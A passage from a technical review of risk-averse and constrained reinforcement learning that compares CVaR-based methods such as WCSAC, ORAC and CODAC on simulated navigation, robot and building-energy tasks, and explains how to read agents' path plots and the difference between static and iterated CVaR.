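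Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), limits the CVaR of the cost instead. It extends soft actor-critic, a common method in which one neural network, the actor, chooses actions and others, the critics, estimate their consequences. Soft actor-critic also rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its choices. WCSAC adds a safety critic that estimates the mean $Q_C$ and variance $V_C$ of the cost still to come. It treats this cost as normally distributed, which gives a simple formula for the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$:

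$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_C(s,a)},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the factor before the square root is 2.06, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 0.80. The actor maximises the expected reward minus $\kappa\,\Gamma_\alpha$, where $\kappa$ is a learned penalty weight like the one used for the torque limits.

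*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adapted the Guarded Maze to this setting. The rewards are unchanged, except that the guard no longer reduces them. Instead, crossing the guarded zone incurs a cost of 20 if a guard is present and 2 otherwise, while the long path always incurs a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5, and the risk level is 0.05.

| Behaviour | Mean cost | CVaR of cost |
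|---|---|---|
| Short path, guard in 15% of episodes | 4.7 | 20 |
| Short path, guard in 10% of episodes | 3.8 | 20 |
| Long path | 4 | 4 |
| Neither path | 0 | 0 |

Of the two paths to the goal, only the long one keeps the CVaR within the limit. A risk-neutral agent, which limits only the mean cost, takes the short path. WCSAC sometimes learned to take neither path.

The paper suggests that WCSAC overestimates the cost of the long path and therefore explores it too little. The true cost is only one point below the limit, so a small error is enough to rule the path out. In the normal approximation, an estimate with the correct mean of 4 would exceed the limit if its standard deviation were above 0.49. The maze test used a later version of WCSAC that learns quantiles of the cost, but the margin for error was the same.

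Such a mistake can sustain itself. Once both paths seem too costly, the agent avoids them and gathers little new data about the long one, so its cost estimate for that path stays too high. Avoiding both paths also satisfies the constraint without incurring any cost. This explanation fits the behaviour, but the paper does not report the cost estimates that would confirm it.

### A separate policy for exploring

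The paper's remedy is Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic, or ORAC. It keeps WCSAC's training rules but collects data with a separate exploration policy. This policy favours actions that might earn a high reward at an acceptable cost, given how uncertain the estimates still are.

ORAC measures that uncertainty by training several critics from different starting values and comparing their answers. For the reward, it takes the mean of two critics plus a multiple of their standard deviation:

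$$\hat Q_R = \mu_R + \beta_R\,\sigma_R .$$

For the cost, it lowers each estimated quantile by a multiple of the critics' standard deviation and then averages the upper quantiles:

$$\hat q_k = \mu_k - \beta_C\,\sigma_k .$$

Suppose two critics estimate the cost of the long path at 5 and 9. Their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is 2, so with $\beta_C = 2$, the value used in the maze, the lower bound is 3. The path now seems within the limit of 5, so the agent has a reason to try it. As the agent gathers data, both estimates should converge to the true cost of 4, and the bound rises to 4.

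The guard still deters the agent, because ORAC lowers its cost estimate only where its critics disagree. If both critics have learned a cost of 20 for the worst crossings of the guarded zone, the lower bound stays at 20.

The exploration policy also changes how much weight the cost receives in each situation:

$$\bar\lambda = \max\{0,\; \lambda - (d - \hat Q_C)\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight learned during training, $d$ is the limit and $\hat Q_C$ is the optimistic CVaR of the cost. With $\lambda = 1.5$ and $d = 5$, an estimate of 3 reduces the weight to zero, and the agent explores for reward alone. An estimate of 20 raises it to 16.5.

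At each step, ORAC explores by shifting the learned policy's average action in the direction that most improves $\hat Q_R - \bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C$. A bound keeps the exploration policy close to the learned one, and the permitted shift shrinks to zero by the end of training, so the final policy acts without optimism.

### ORAC in the maze

The maze experiment used ten seeds and 500,000 steps per run. The paper counts a run as successful if the agent learned the long path, and includes each failed run in the average as 500,000 steps.

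| Guard probability | Method | Learned the long path | Average steps, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

ORAC was much more reliable, but the step counts overstate its speed because they include failed runs. At a guard probability of 15%, the six successful WCSAC runs averaged 180,000 steps, fewer than ORAC's 230,000. At 10%, the successful runs took about 250,000 steps with WCSAC and 204,000 with ORAC.

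Both methods learned less reliably when the guard was rarer, even though the best path was the same. The paper doesn't explain why, but with fewer encounters, the critics may take longer to learn where the high costs come from.

Optimism alone did not solve the exploration problem. In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner of the maze, so the researchers added a one-point bonus there to encourage them to explore the long path. The success rates in the table depend on this bonus, which a designer could add only after learning where the safe path is.

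### Reaching goals, pressing buttons and heating a building

The paper also tested ORAC on two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulations with separate rewards and safety costs. In PointGoal1, a simple robot has to reach a goal while avoiding fixed obstacles. In PointButton1, it has to press the correct button among moving and fixed obstacles. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the safety cost, which is limited to 10 per episode. Episodes lasted 400 steps, and each method trained for 5 million steps with ten seeds.

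The table gives the CVaR at the risk level used in training. SAC-Lagrangian, the risk-neutral method, limits the mean cost, and its results show how much reward the robot could get with less caution.

| Task and risk level | Method | Reward | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 0.5 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 25.4 |
| PointGoal1, 0.5 | WCSAC | 33.8 | 8.7 |
| PointGoal1, 0.5 | ORAC | 34.2 | 8.9 |
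| PointGoal1, 0.25 | WCSAC | 32.1 | 10.6 |
| PointGoal1, 0.25 | ORAC | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, 0.5 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 29.4 |
| PointButton1, 0.5 | WCSAC | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| PointButton1, 0.5 | ORAC | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, 0.25 | WCSAC | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| PointButton1, 0.25 | ORAC | 11.2 | 12.7 |

In PointGoal1, at a risk level of 0.5, both risk-averse methods cut the tail cost by about two thirds and lost less than 4% of the reward. There was little excessive caution for ORAC to correct, and its advantage over WCSAC was small. In PointButton1, ORAC brought the cost within the limit at a risk level of 0.5 but not at 0.25.

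The paper calls ORAC's higher reward in PointButton1 at 0.25 significant, but the rewards were 11.2 ± 3.1 and 10.1 ± 3.7 over ten seeds, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The results also depended on the amount of optimism. Of the three values of $\beta_C$ and three of $\beta_R$ tested in PointButton1 at 0.5, only the combination from the main experiment kept the tail cost below 10. The tail cost was 14.3 with $\beta_C = 0.5$ and 13.5 with $\beta_R = 5$. These tests used only four seeds, but they suggest that a designer has to tune both values for the task.

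The last experiment used CityLearn, a simulation of energy use in buildings. The agent has to keep a building at a comfortable temperature while drawing as little power as possible from the grid. Random power cuts may last several hours, so a cautious agent should keep energy in its battery. The agent can prepare for power cuts but can't affect how often they happen. The risk level was 0.05, and the monthly cost limit was 720.

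| Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −605.9 | 772.6 | 861.2 |
| WCSAC | −1417.6 | 623.3 | 699.7 |
| ORAC | −1299.3 | 629.6 | 702.8 |

ORAC recovered about 15% of the reward WCSAC had given up, and its tail cost rose only 3 points. It also kept the temperature within bounds more often during power cuts. Both methods still stayed well below the limit, which suggests some of the remaining caution was unnecessary.

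Extra exploration may cause extra harm during training, but the paper doesn't report the total cost either method incurred while collecting data. Early in training on PointGoal1, ORAC's policy had a lower cost than WCSAC's in periodic evaluations. But those evaluations measure the learned policy, and the optimistic policy that collected the data could have behaved differently. The authors state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy at the end of training.

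### The price of avoiding every violation

A stricter constraint can reduce reward far more. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) trained the same simple robot on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. The baseline is PPO trained without a safety constraint, and the figures are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

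| Task | Cost without constraint | Cost with constraint | Reward without constraint | Reward with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained agent avoided every violation in these episodes. It earned 38% less reward than the unconstrained agent in the Goal task and 89% less in the Button task, so it hardly pressed the correct buttons in that task. The table cannot show whether this is too cautious, because that depends on how much reward a safe agent could earn. In the Push task, the unconstrained agent earned less than the constrained one, so it had not found the best policy even for its simpler objective.

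The form of the constraint helps explain the large loss in performance. Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to the cost of individual steps, whereas WCSAC and ORAC apply it to the sum of future costs. In the navigation tasks, a step costs either 0 or 1. If the agent breaks a rule in a fraction $p$ of its steps, with later steps discounted, the CVaR at level $\beta$ is $p/\beta$, capped at 1. Limiting the CVaR to a value $c$ below 1 therefore limits the average violation rate to $\beta c$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the agent may break the rules only a tenth as often as under an ordinary limit of $c$. The method makes the average constraint stricter, but it does not distinguish an agent that breaks a rule once in every episode from one that breaks many rules in a few episodes.

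### Giving up the task without becoming safer

An agent can also lose most of its reward and still be dangerous in its worst episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured the worst 10% of episodes in Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25 over 1,000 steps. Two standard methods that limit only the mean cost had these results in PointGoal1.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR of cost at 0.1 |
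|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) kept its mean cost within the limit but earned almost no return. Its worst episodes were still slightly worse than those of SAC-Lagrangian.

Stronger constraints did not help. Tetteh and Fleming tried four types, including a critic that penalised the upper quantiles of the cost in each state. As the penalties increased, the agents became over-conservative. Their return fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose.

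Another algorithm, adapted from ORAC and also using optimistic exploration, kept the tail cost within the cost limit on every seed in three of four locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. It failed in all four navigation tasks. In PointPush1, its mean cost was 20, below the limit, but its CVaR was 204 and its return was close to zero.

An agent that barely moves towards its goal can still have a high cost if it stays in a hazard, because it loses a point for every step it spends there. The cost curves are consistent with this, since violations in the worst navigation episodes build up over long stretches. A penalty that discourages movement in general could therefore make some episodes worse.

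Tetteh and Fleming found that the tail could be controlled in tasks where agents often produced episodes that were both safe and rewarding. In the HalfCheetah locomotion task, all 200 test episodes were safe, with a median return of 2,931. In PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those had a high return. They treat this as an observed pattern rather than a rule, because all the successes were in locomotion tasks and all the failures were in navigation tasks.

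One experiment varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 to separate the two explanations. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the tail cost reached 397. The experiment used only one seed, and the tail cost exceeded the limit even with a single hazard.

Safe navigation may still be possible despite these failures. ORAC and WCSAC kept the tail of the cost distribution in PointGoal1 near or below their limit while earning a reward above 32. Their limit allowed the same cost per step, at 10 per 400 steps compared with 25 per 1,000. But they trained for five times as long, used a faster version of the simulation, and measured the worst 25% or 50% of episodes instead of the worst 10%.

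The Goal agent of Lee and colleagues comes closer to a counterexample. It trained for 10 million steps and had no violations in ten episodes, with a reward of 13.56. If it is equally safe in other episodes, the collapse in PointGoal1 was a learning failure. Ten episodes are too few to establish that it is, because an agent with a 10% chance of a violation in each episode would still complete ten without one about 35% of the time.

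## Risky PointMass and Risky Ant: reading caution from plotted paths

An agent with a low return may be avoiding a hazard, or it may be bad at the task. Researchers therefore often plot the paths their agents take. Several papers on offline reinforcement learning do this for the same two simulated tasks, Risky PointMass and Risky Ant, in which a hazardous disc lies in the way of the goal. The plots quickly show which agents go around the disc, but they are much less reliable evidence of why an agent missed the goal or whether its detour was longer than necessary.

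### The two tasks

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) designed Risky PointMass and Risky Ant to test CODAC, the offline method they present in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. In Risky PointMass, the agent is a point confined to a unit square. The goal is near one corner, at (0.1, 0.1), and a disc of radius 0.3 is centred at (0.5, 0.5). Each episode starts at a random point outside the disc and at least 0.1 from the walls.

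The agent can move up to 0.1 along each axis per step. At every step it loses 0.1 points plus its distance from the goal, and at each step inside the disc it loses another 50 points with probability 0.1. The episode ends when the agent comes within 0.1 of the goal, or after 100 steps.

Risky Ant replaces the point with a simulated four-legged robot. The goal is at (10, 10), and the disc has its centre at (5, 5) and a radius of 3. The robot starts outside the disc with both coordinates between 0 and 7. At each step, it receives a penalty equal to its distance from the goal and a small bonus for speed. It has up to 200 steps. The paper doesn't give a boundary for this area.

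The paper's appendix gives two versions of the Ant rules. In one, each step in the disc carries an extra penalty of 50 points with probability 0.1. In the other, the extra penalty is 90 points with probability 0.05. The average penalties are similar, at 5 and 4.5 points per step. One version ends the episode within 0.1 of the goal and the other within 1. This difference matters more for reading a plot, because a path that ends half a unit from the goal succeeds under one rule and fails under the other.

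Ma and colleagues collected data by training a risk-neutral agent for 100 episodes in PointMass and 5,000 in Ant and recording its steps. The data include clumsy early attempts and later, more direct trips. The offline methods learned from these records alone.

### What each route is worth

In PointMass, a hand calculation suggests that even a risk-neutral agent should not take the shorter path through the disc. The values below assume a start in the far corner, at (0.9, 0.9), no discounting, and a reward counted after each move.

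| Behaviour | Steps | Steps in the disc | Mean return | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the disc | 8 | 5 | −30 | −100 |
| Around the disc | 12 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Waiting | 100 | 0 | −123 | −123 |

Going around the disc lowers the return by about 3 points compared with a lucky crossing, while a single step in the disc loses 5 points on average. The safe path is therefore best under both objectives, and an agent that crosses the disc has not found the best policy even for the mean. PointMass tests whether an agent learns to avoid a rare loss, but not whether it will give up average return for safety. Waiting is far worse than taking the safe path, so an agent that avoided the goal would have failed to learn.

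Many starting points don't test an agent's caution, because the disc isn't on the straight line from them to the goal. Measured by area, the disc lies on that line for about 44% of possible starts in PointMass and about 96% in Ant.

### CODAC's penalty on unfamiliar actions

An offline agent cannot try an action to check its estimate of the return. Some estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data will be too high by chance, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions whose returns are overestimated. CODAC counters this by lowering its estimates for unfamiliar actions.

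It learns the quantiles of the return for each action in each state. In the simplest version that Ma and colleagues analyse, each update changes the estimated quantile $q_\tau$ to

$$\tilde q_\tau = q_\tau - \frac{k}{2}\left(\frac{p}{d} - 1\right),$$

where $d$ is the share of recorded visits to the state in which the agent took the action, $p$ is the probability that a policy guided by the current estimates would take it, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty.

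Suppose $k = 2$ and the policy would take an action 40% of the time. If the action appears in 10% of the records, the update lowers all its quantiles by 3 points. If it appears in 60%, the update raises them by a third of a point. Estimates for earlier states build on those for later ones, so the reductions add up along an unfamiliar path.

Ma and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough $k$, the learned quantiles are very likely to lie below the true ones. The gap can be large; for a simulated walking robot, CODAC predicted a mean return of 55.7, but test runs averaged 240.2.

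This penalty depends on how familiar an action is, not on how dangerous it is. It can keep an agent away from an unknown hazard, but it can also deter it from a safe detour that rarely appears in the data. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025) similarly argue in *RAMAC* that methods of this kind can undervalue rare actions that do appear in the data and lead to high returns. They did not test this on PointMass or Ant.

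Ma and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by running trial episodes in the simulator. A designer with only recorded data could not run such episodes to check whether the penalty was too strong.

### A detour that pays, and part of one that does not

Ma and colleagues tested two versions of CODAC with the same kind of penalty. CODAC-C maximises CVaR at a risk level of 0.1, and CODAC-N maximises the mean. They also tested ORAAC, which maximises CVaR while imitating the recorded actions, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which maximises the mean and penalises unfamiliar actions. They ran each method for 100 test episodes from the same set of starting states and averaged the results over five seeds. The last column counts steps over all 100 episodes.

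| PointMass agent | Mean | Median | CVaR at 0.1 | Steps in the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that supplied the data | −7.69 | −3.82 | −49.9 | 94 |
| CODAC-C | −6.05 | −4.89 | −14.73 | 0 |
| CODAC-N | −8.60 | −4.05 | −51.96 | 108.3 |
| ORAAC | −10.67 | −4.55 | −64.12 | 138.7 |
| CQL | −7.51 | −4.18 | −43.44 | 93.4 |

CODAC-C never entered the disc. Compared with the agent that supplied the data, it lost about 1 point at the median but gained 35 in the worst tenth of episodes, and its mean was better too. A plot of the 100 test paths is consistent with the table, since only the CODAC-C paths go around the disc. CODAC-N crossed the disc despite the penalty on unfamiliar actions, so the CVaR objective explains why their paths differ.

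According to Ma and colleagues, no behaviour in the recorded data avoids the disc completely. CODAC-C may have built its route from safe steps in different episodes. ORAAC also maximises CVaR, but it imitates the recorded actions and had the worst tail returns of all.

The tail values fit the rules of the task. The agent that supplied the data spent 94 steps in the disc over 100 episodes, and each step had a 10% chance of a 50-point penalty, so it should have incurred about nine penalties. Nearly all of them would fall in the ten worst episodes, which gives a CVaR close to −50.

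CODAC-C incurred no penalties, so its CVaR of −14.73 comes entirely from time and distance. By the hand calculation, even a trip from the far corner should lose only about 8 points, or 9 if the reward is counted before each move. The agent's worst trips were therefore longer or slower than safety required. Ma and colleagues describe the agent as moving away from the disc before heading for the goal, which could explain some of the difference.

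The returns also limit how often CODAC-C can have missed the goal. An episode that never reaches the goal lasts 100 steps and loses more than 0.2 points per step, so its return is below −20. If the worst ten episodes average −14.73 and none of them is better than the median, at most about six episodes can have failed.

### A robot that misses the goal without being cautious

The results are less clear in Risky Ant.

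| Ant agent | Mean | Median | CVaR at 0.1 | Steps in the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that supplied the data | −866.1 | −833.3 | −1422.7 | 2,247 |
| CODAC-C | −456.0 | −433.4 | −686.6 | 347.8 |
| CODAC-N | −432.7 | −395.1 | −847.1 | 936.0 |
| ORAAC | −788.1 | −795.3 | −1247.2 | 1,196 |
| CQL | −967.8 | −858.5 | −1887.3 | 1,854.3 |

Ma and colleagues report that CQL neither reached the goal nor avoided the disc. They suggest that the robot's many joints made the task too hard for CQL. The method is called "conservative" because of how it treats unfamiliar actions, not hazards. It maximises the mean return, and its robot spent about 18 steps per episode in the disc, five times as many as CODAC-C. A plot of the paths alone could make this failure look like extreme caution, because the paths stop short of the goal.

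The CQL robot usually covered a good part of the distance to the goal. It lost 968 points on average, including its penalties in the disc. The average start is nearly 11 units from the goal, so a robot that stood still for 200 steps would lose about 2,200.

The plotted Ant paths show CODAC-C as the most risk-averse agent, and Ma and colleagues say that it avoids the disc and still reaches the goal. But the table lists 348 steps by CODAC-C inside the disc. That could mean three or four steps in every episode, or two episodes in which the robot was stuck there most of the time.

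CODAC-C spent 348 ± 70 steps in the disc, far fewer than CODAC-N's 936 ± 186. Its advantage in CVaR is less certain, at −687 ± 150 compared with −847 ± 309. Its mean return was slightly worse, so the robot may have given up some of it for safety, but that difference also lies within the variation between seeds.

The paper does not report what share of the Ant robots reached the goal, and the share cannot be inferred from the returns. If an episode ends when the robot comes within 1 unit of the goal, a robot that stayed just outside that distance could lose little more than 200 points in a full episode, which is better than every agent's median in the table.

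### Later agents on the same tasks

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested UDAC on both tasks in *Uncertainty-aware Distributional Offline Reinforcement Learning*. UDAC imitates the recorded actions with a diffusion model, which generates an action by removing noise from a random starting point in several steps. It then shifts this action by a limited amount to improve its CVaR. Fukazawa and colleagues point out that the shifted action can still fall outside the range the data cover if the imitated action is already near the edge.

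*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) uses diffusion to generate a whole plan as a sequence of 32 future states. An estimate of the plan's CVaR steers each noise-removal step towards safer plans. Another network then computes the actions needed to follow the plan. The designer can change the risk level after training.

| Agent | PointMass median | PointMass CVaR at 0.1 | PointMass steps in the disc | Ant CVaR at 0.1 | Ant steps in the disc |
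|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC-C | −4.9 | −14.7 | 0 | −687 | 348 |
| UDAC | −4.2 | −12.4 | 0 | −599 | 292 |
| RS-Diffuser | −3.6 | −9.9 | 0 | −574 | 269 |

All three agents stayed out of the disc in PointMass, but the two newer ones had better returns. This supports the hand calculation that CODAC-C's trips were longer or slower than necessary. RS-Diffuser's median return is slightly better than that of the risk-neutral agent that supplied Ma and colleagues' data, so CODAC-C did not have to lose a point at the median to stay safe. In Ant, the differences between UDAC and RS-Diffuser are no larger than about the variation between seeds.

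These tables are not independent. Chen and colleagues' averages for CODAC, ORAAC and CQL are almost exactly those of Ma and colleagues, although the standard deviations differ. Gong's figures for these methods and for UDAC match those of Chen and colleagues. The later papers probably reused the earlier results, so differences in setup could explain part of the progress.

Chen and colleagues also plot Ant paths. They report that UDAC consistently approaches the goal and avoids most of the disc. Diffusion-QL, a risk-neutral method, missed the goal and spent 1,902 steps in the disc, which they attribute to its skill at imitating data from a risk-neutral agent. This is a second case in which an agent stopped short without being risk-averse. Gong's paper illustrates the Ant task but does not plot the trained agents' paths.

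In *CDSA*, Liu, Yang and Li (2024) used PointMass to show the effect of correcting actions after training. Their method makes two small adjustments to each action, one towards actions that are common in the data and the other to steer the agent towards common states. In their plots, the paths of a shortest-path planner and of CQL cross the disc, while the corrected paths go around it. They give no returns or arrival rates for this task.

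The data in that experiment came from a trained CODAC agent. If that agent avoided the disc, as CODAC-C did, familiar states were also safe, so the correction only had to lead back to them. With the original risk-neutral data, the same correction might have steered the agent into the disc.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on a map with rivers, mountains and ice, where accidents are unlikely but cause large losses. The training data contained only paths that avoid these areas, and the corrected agent avoided them too. Liu and colleagues then added goods to collect in one task and an airport in another to test whether the correction still worked when the task changed, not because agents had avoided the goal or left the map.

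### Few reports of agents that leave

None of these papers describes an agent leaving the task area or a wall added in response. PointMass had its boundary from the beginning. The closest cases, the pendulum and the simulated motors described earlier, did not involve tail-risk training, and the proposed remedies were penalties or bonuses. There is therefore too little published evidence to say how often risk-averse agents leave the task area.

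Reports of agents that avoid the goal are easier to find. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that took neither path in a maze, and addresses this by changing how the agent explores. Mead and colleagues changed the step costs in the Guarded Maze, and neither change involved a wall.

The rewards in Risky Ant give agents little reason to leave. In the altered Guarded Maze, agents benefited from leaving because it ended the step penalties. The published rules for Ant describe no such exit, and a robot 20 units from the goal loses 20 points per step. A robot that wandered off would therefore be failing to learn the task.

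### How to read a path plot

Five measurements help distinguish caution from other kinds of failure.

| Measurement | Possible sign of too much caution | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Where paths end | Near the start, against a wall or in an empty corner | The robot fell or never learned to walk |
| Share of episodes that arrive | Low, with almost no time in the hazard | Poor control, if time in the hazard is high |
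| Length compared with the shortest safe path | Much longer from the same start | Unsteady movement |
| Steps in the hazard | None, with a wide margin everywhere | A margin that noise makes necessary |
| Exits | Paths cross the edge of the task area | Loss of control near the edge |

For a round hazard, the shortest safe path can be calculated exactly. It runs straight to the edge of the disc, follows the edge, and then runs straight to the goal. If the disc blocks the direct line, the length is

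$$L = \sqrt{d_s^2-r^2}+\sqrt{d_g^2-r^2}+r\left(\theta-\arccos\frac{r}{d_s}-\arccos\frac{r}{d_g}\right),$$

where $r$ is the radius of the disc, $d_s$ and $d_g$ are the distances of the start and the goal from its centre, and $\theta$ is the angle between them in radians, as seen from the centre.

In PointMass, the shortest safe path is 14% longer than the straight line from the far corner and 29% longer from a start directly behind the disc. In Ant, it is 9% and 23% longer, respectively. A path twice as long as the straight line is therefore hard to justify by the hazard alone, at least without noise.

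A path's length on the plot may not be proportional to the time it takes. The PointMass agent can move 0.1 along both axes at once, so it travels fastest diagonally. The safe path from the far corner is only 14% longer than the direct one but takes 12 steps instead of 8.

Path lengths should also be compared together with the share of runs that reach the goal. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) planned routes across a terrain map and then tested them on maps with errors. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of 400 runs, compared with 5 for the risk-averse policy. The average cost of successful runs, which leaves out this difference, was 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.9 for the risk-averse one, only 4% higher.

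An agent's tendency to leave the task area can be particularly easy to miss in a plot. A figure whose axes stop at the edge of the area may cut off the paths that go beyond it. A wall can also hide this tendency, because the agent may press against the wall or move along it instead of leaving. In PointMass, such a path might look like a wide but deliberate detour.

### What the paths leave out

A plotted path does not show the agent's return. A PointMass agent that takes five steps through the disc has a 59% chance of avoiding the penalty, so the same path can have a return of −5 or −55. The plot may also leave out the events that make the agent cautious. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* shows its underwater robot's paths in one small, fixed environment where nothing destroys the robot. The paths show the robot cautiously transmitting early, but not the crashes that make doing so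 worthwhile.

A plot can also hide differences between seeds. Ma and colleagues plotted 100 PointMass paths per method, while their table covers five seeds with 100 episodes each. *ACReL* averages the behaviour of ten agents in some of its lava-grid plots and attributes the visible noise to unstable training. Averaging can create a path that no agent took. If half the agents pass to the left of a disc and half to the right, their average path can run through the disc.

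The choice of starting points can make agents look more or less cautious. If a PointMass plot included only starts with a clear direct line to the goal, risk-neutral agents would also take safe paths. Path lengths are not comparable when methods start from different points, so Ma and colleagues used the same starting points for all methods.

Test runs may also contain less randomness than training. In Greenberg and colleagues' Guarded Maze, the agent sampled its moves from the policy during training but took the most probable move in tests. Its movements are still noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 along each axis. An agent that aims for a point 0.3 from the straight edge of a hazard will land inside the hazard on about 7% of such steps. If a researcher plotted its path without that noise, a wider margin would look like wasted distance.

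## Risk counted again at every step

An agent may also keep a wide margin around a hazard because of how its objective measures risk over time. Most of the agents discussed so far were meant to maximise static CVaR. Dynamic risk objectives instead measure risk again at every step. This makes planning simpler, but small risks along a route can then add up to a loss that hardly any real episode would produce.

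### Working back from the end

Dynamic risk with CVaR as its measure is known as iterated CVaR. The best attainable value in a state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(s')\big] \Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary equation of risk-neutral planning, which averages over all possible next states. At lower levels it averages only over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. A planner can start from the last step and work backwards, a procedure called dynamic programming.

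In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) describe the iterated CVaR objective as planning against an adversary that may multiply the probability of each next state by up to $1/\alpha$. This adversary gets a new budget of $1/\alpha$ at every step, whereas ACReL's adversary had one budget of that size for the whole episode.

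Iterated CVaR also keeps an agent's plans consistent over time. A hypothetical delivery robot illustrates the problem with inconsistent plans. The robot first crosses a yard, where it has a 10% chance of losing 20 points in an accident. It then reaches a ramp, which it can take carefully or quickly.

| Way of taking the ramp | Cost | Mean cost | CVaR of cost at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully | 4 with probability 0.2, otherwise 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
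| Quickly | 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 5 |

Under static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, the best plan is to go quickly after an accident and carefully otherwise, which gives a CVaR of 12.5. Any episode with an accident is already among the worst 20%, so from then on only the mean cost matters. Going carefully in both cases gives 12.8, and going quickly in both gives 15.

Suppose the robot has an accident, then recalculates at the ramp, applying the same risk level to the remaining costs. It now prefers the careful option, which has a CVaR of 4 against 5 for the alternative, and abandons its original plan. Iterated CVaR already includes this comparison in the plan, so the robot takes the careful option at the ramp whatever happened in the yard.

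The static plan also requires memory, because the best action at the same ramp depends on whether the robot had an accident. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that most policy gradient methods for CVaR search only among policies that depend on the current state. In this example, such a method could do no better than 12.8.

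### Ten small hazards

Consistency has a drawback when a route contains many independent risks. Suppose the robot must pass ten hazards, each of which adds 1 to the total cost with probability 0.1. The mean total cost is 1. In the worst tenth of trips the total is 2 or more, and the static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 2.85.

The iterated value is 10 because the worst tenth of outcomes at each hazard consists entirely of hits, so the calculation adds a full point for each hazard. A trip reaches 10 only if all ten hazards strike, which happens on one trip in ten billion.

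If the robot can take a detour at a sure cost of 5, it accepts the detour under the iterated measure and refuses it under the static one. If the sure option were instead to stay at the depot at a total cost of 5, the robot would never set out for the goal under the iterated measure. This would be a specification failure if the designer cared about the worst tenth of trips.

Rigter gives a smaller example with two random transitions, each of which goes well or badly with probability 0.5. The four outcomes are equally likely, and the worst two have costs of 4 and 2. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the static CVaR is their average, 3. The dynamic value is 4, because it counts only the bad transition at each step, even though both transitions go badly in only a quarter of runs.

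A designer could try to correct for this by choosing a higher risk level for each step. If that level $\alpha$ is at least 0.1, each hazard in the robot's example contributes $0.1/\alpha$ to the iterated value. The last column below gives the level at which this value equals the static CVaR.

| Hazards on the route | Mean cost | Static CVaR at 0.1 | Iterated CVaR at 0.1 | Matching level per step |
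|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.90 | 5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.85 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 2 | 4.57 | 20 | 0.44 |

No single risk level works for routes of different lengths. The designer also can't check the result as easily, because averaging the worst tenth of test trips gives the static value, not the iterated one.

### The case for caution at every stage

Some researchers want this kind of caution. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks in which the risk of catastrophe must stay low at every stage. Their example is an unmanned helicopter that may suffer a sensing or control failure at any moment. People work nearby, so the policy must always keep the helicopter in a position from which such a failure would not cause a crash, however safe the rest of the flight is.

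On this view, static CVaR suits finance, where a bad outcome costs more money but isn't fatal. Deng and colleagues add that an agent under static CVaR may enter catastrophic states as long as the risk to its total reward remains acceptable. The robot that speeds up after an accident behaves similarly. Its result is already poor, and it risks a 10-point loss to lower its average loss.

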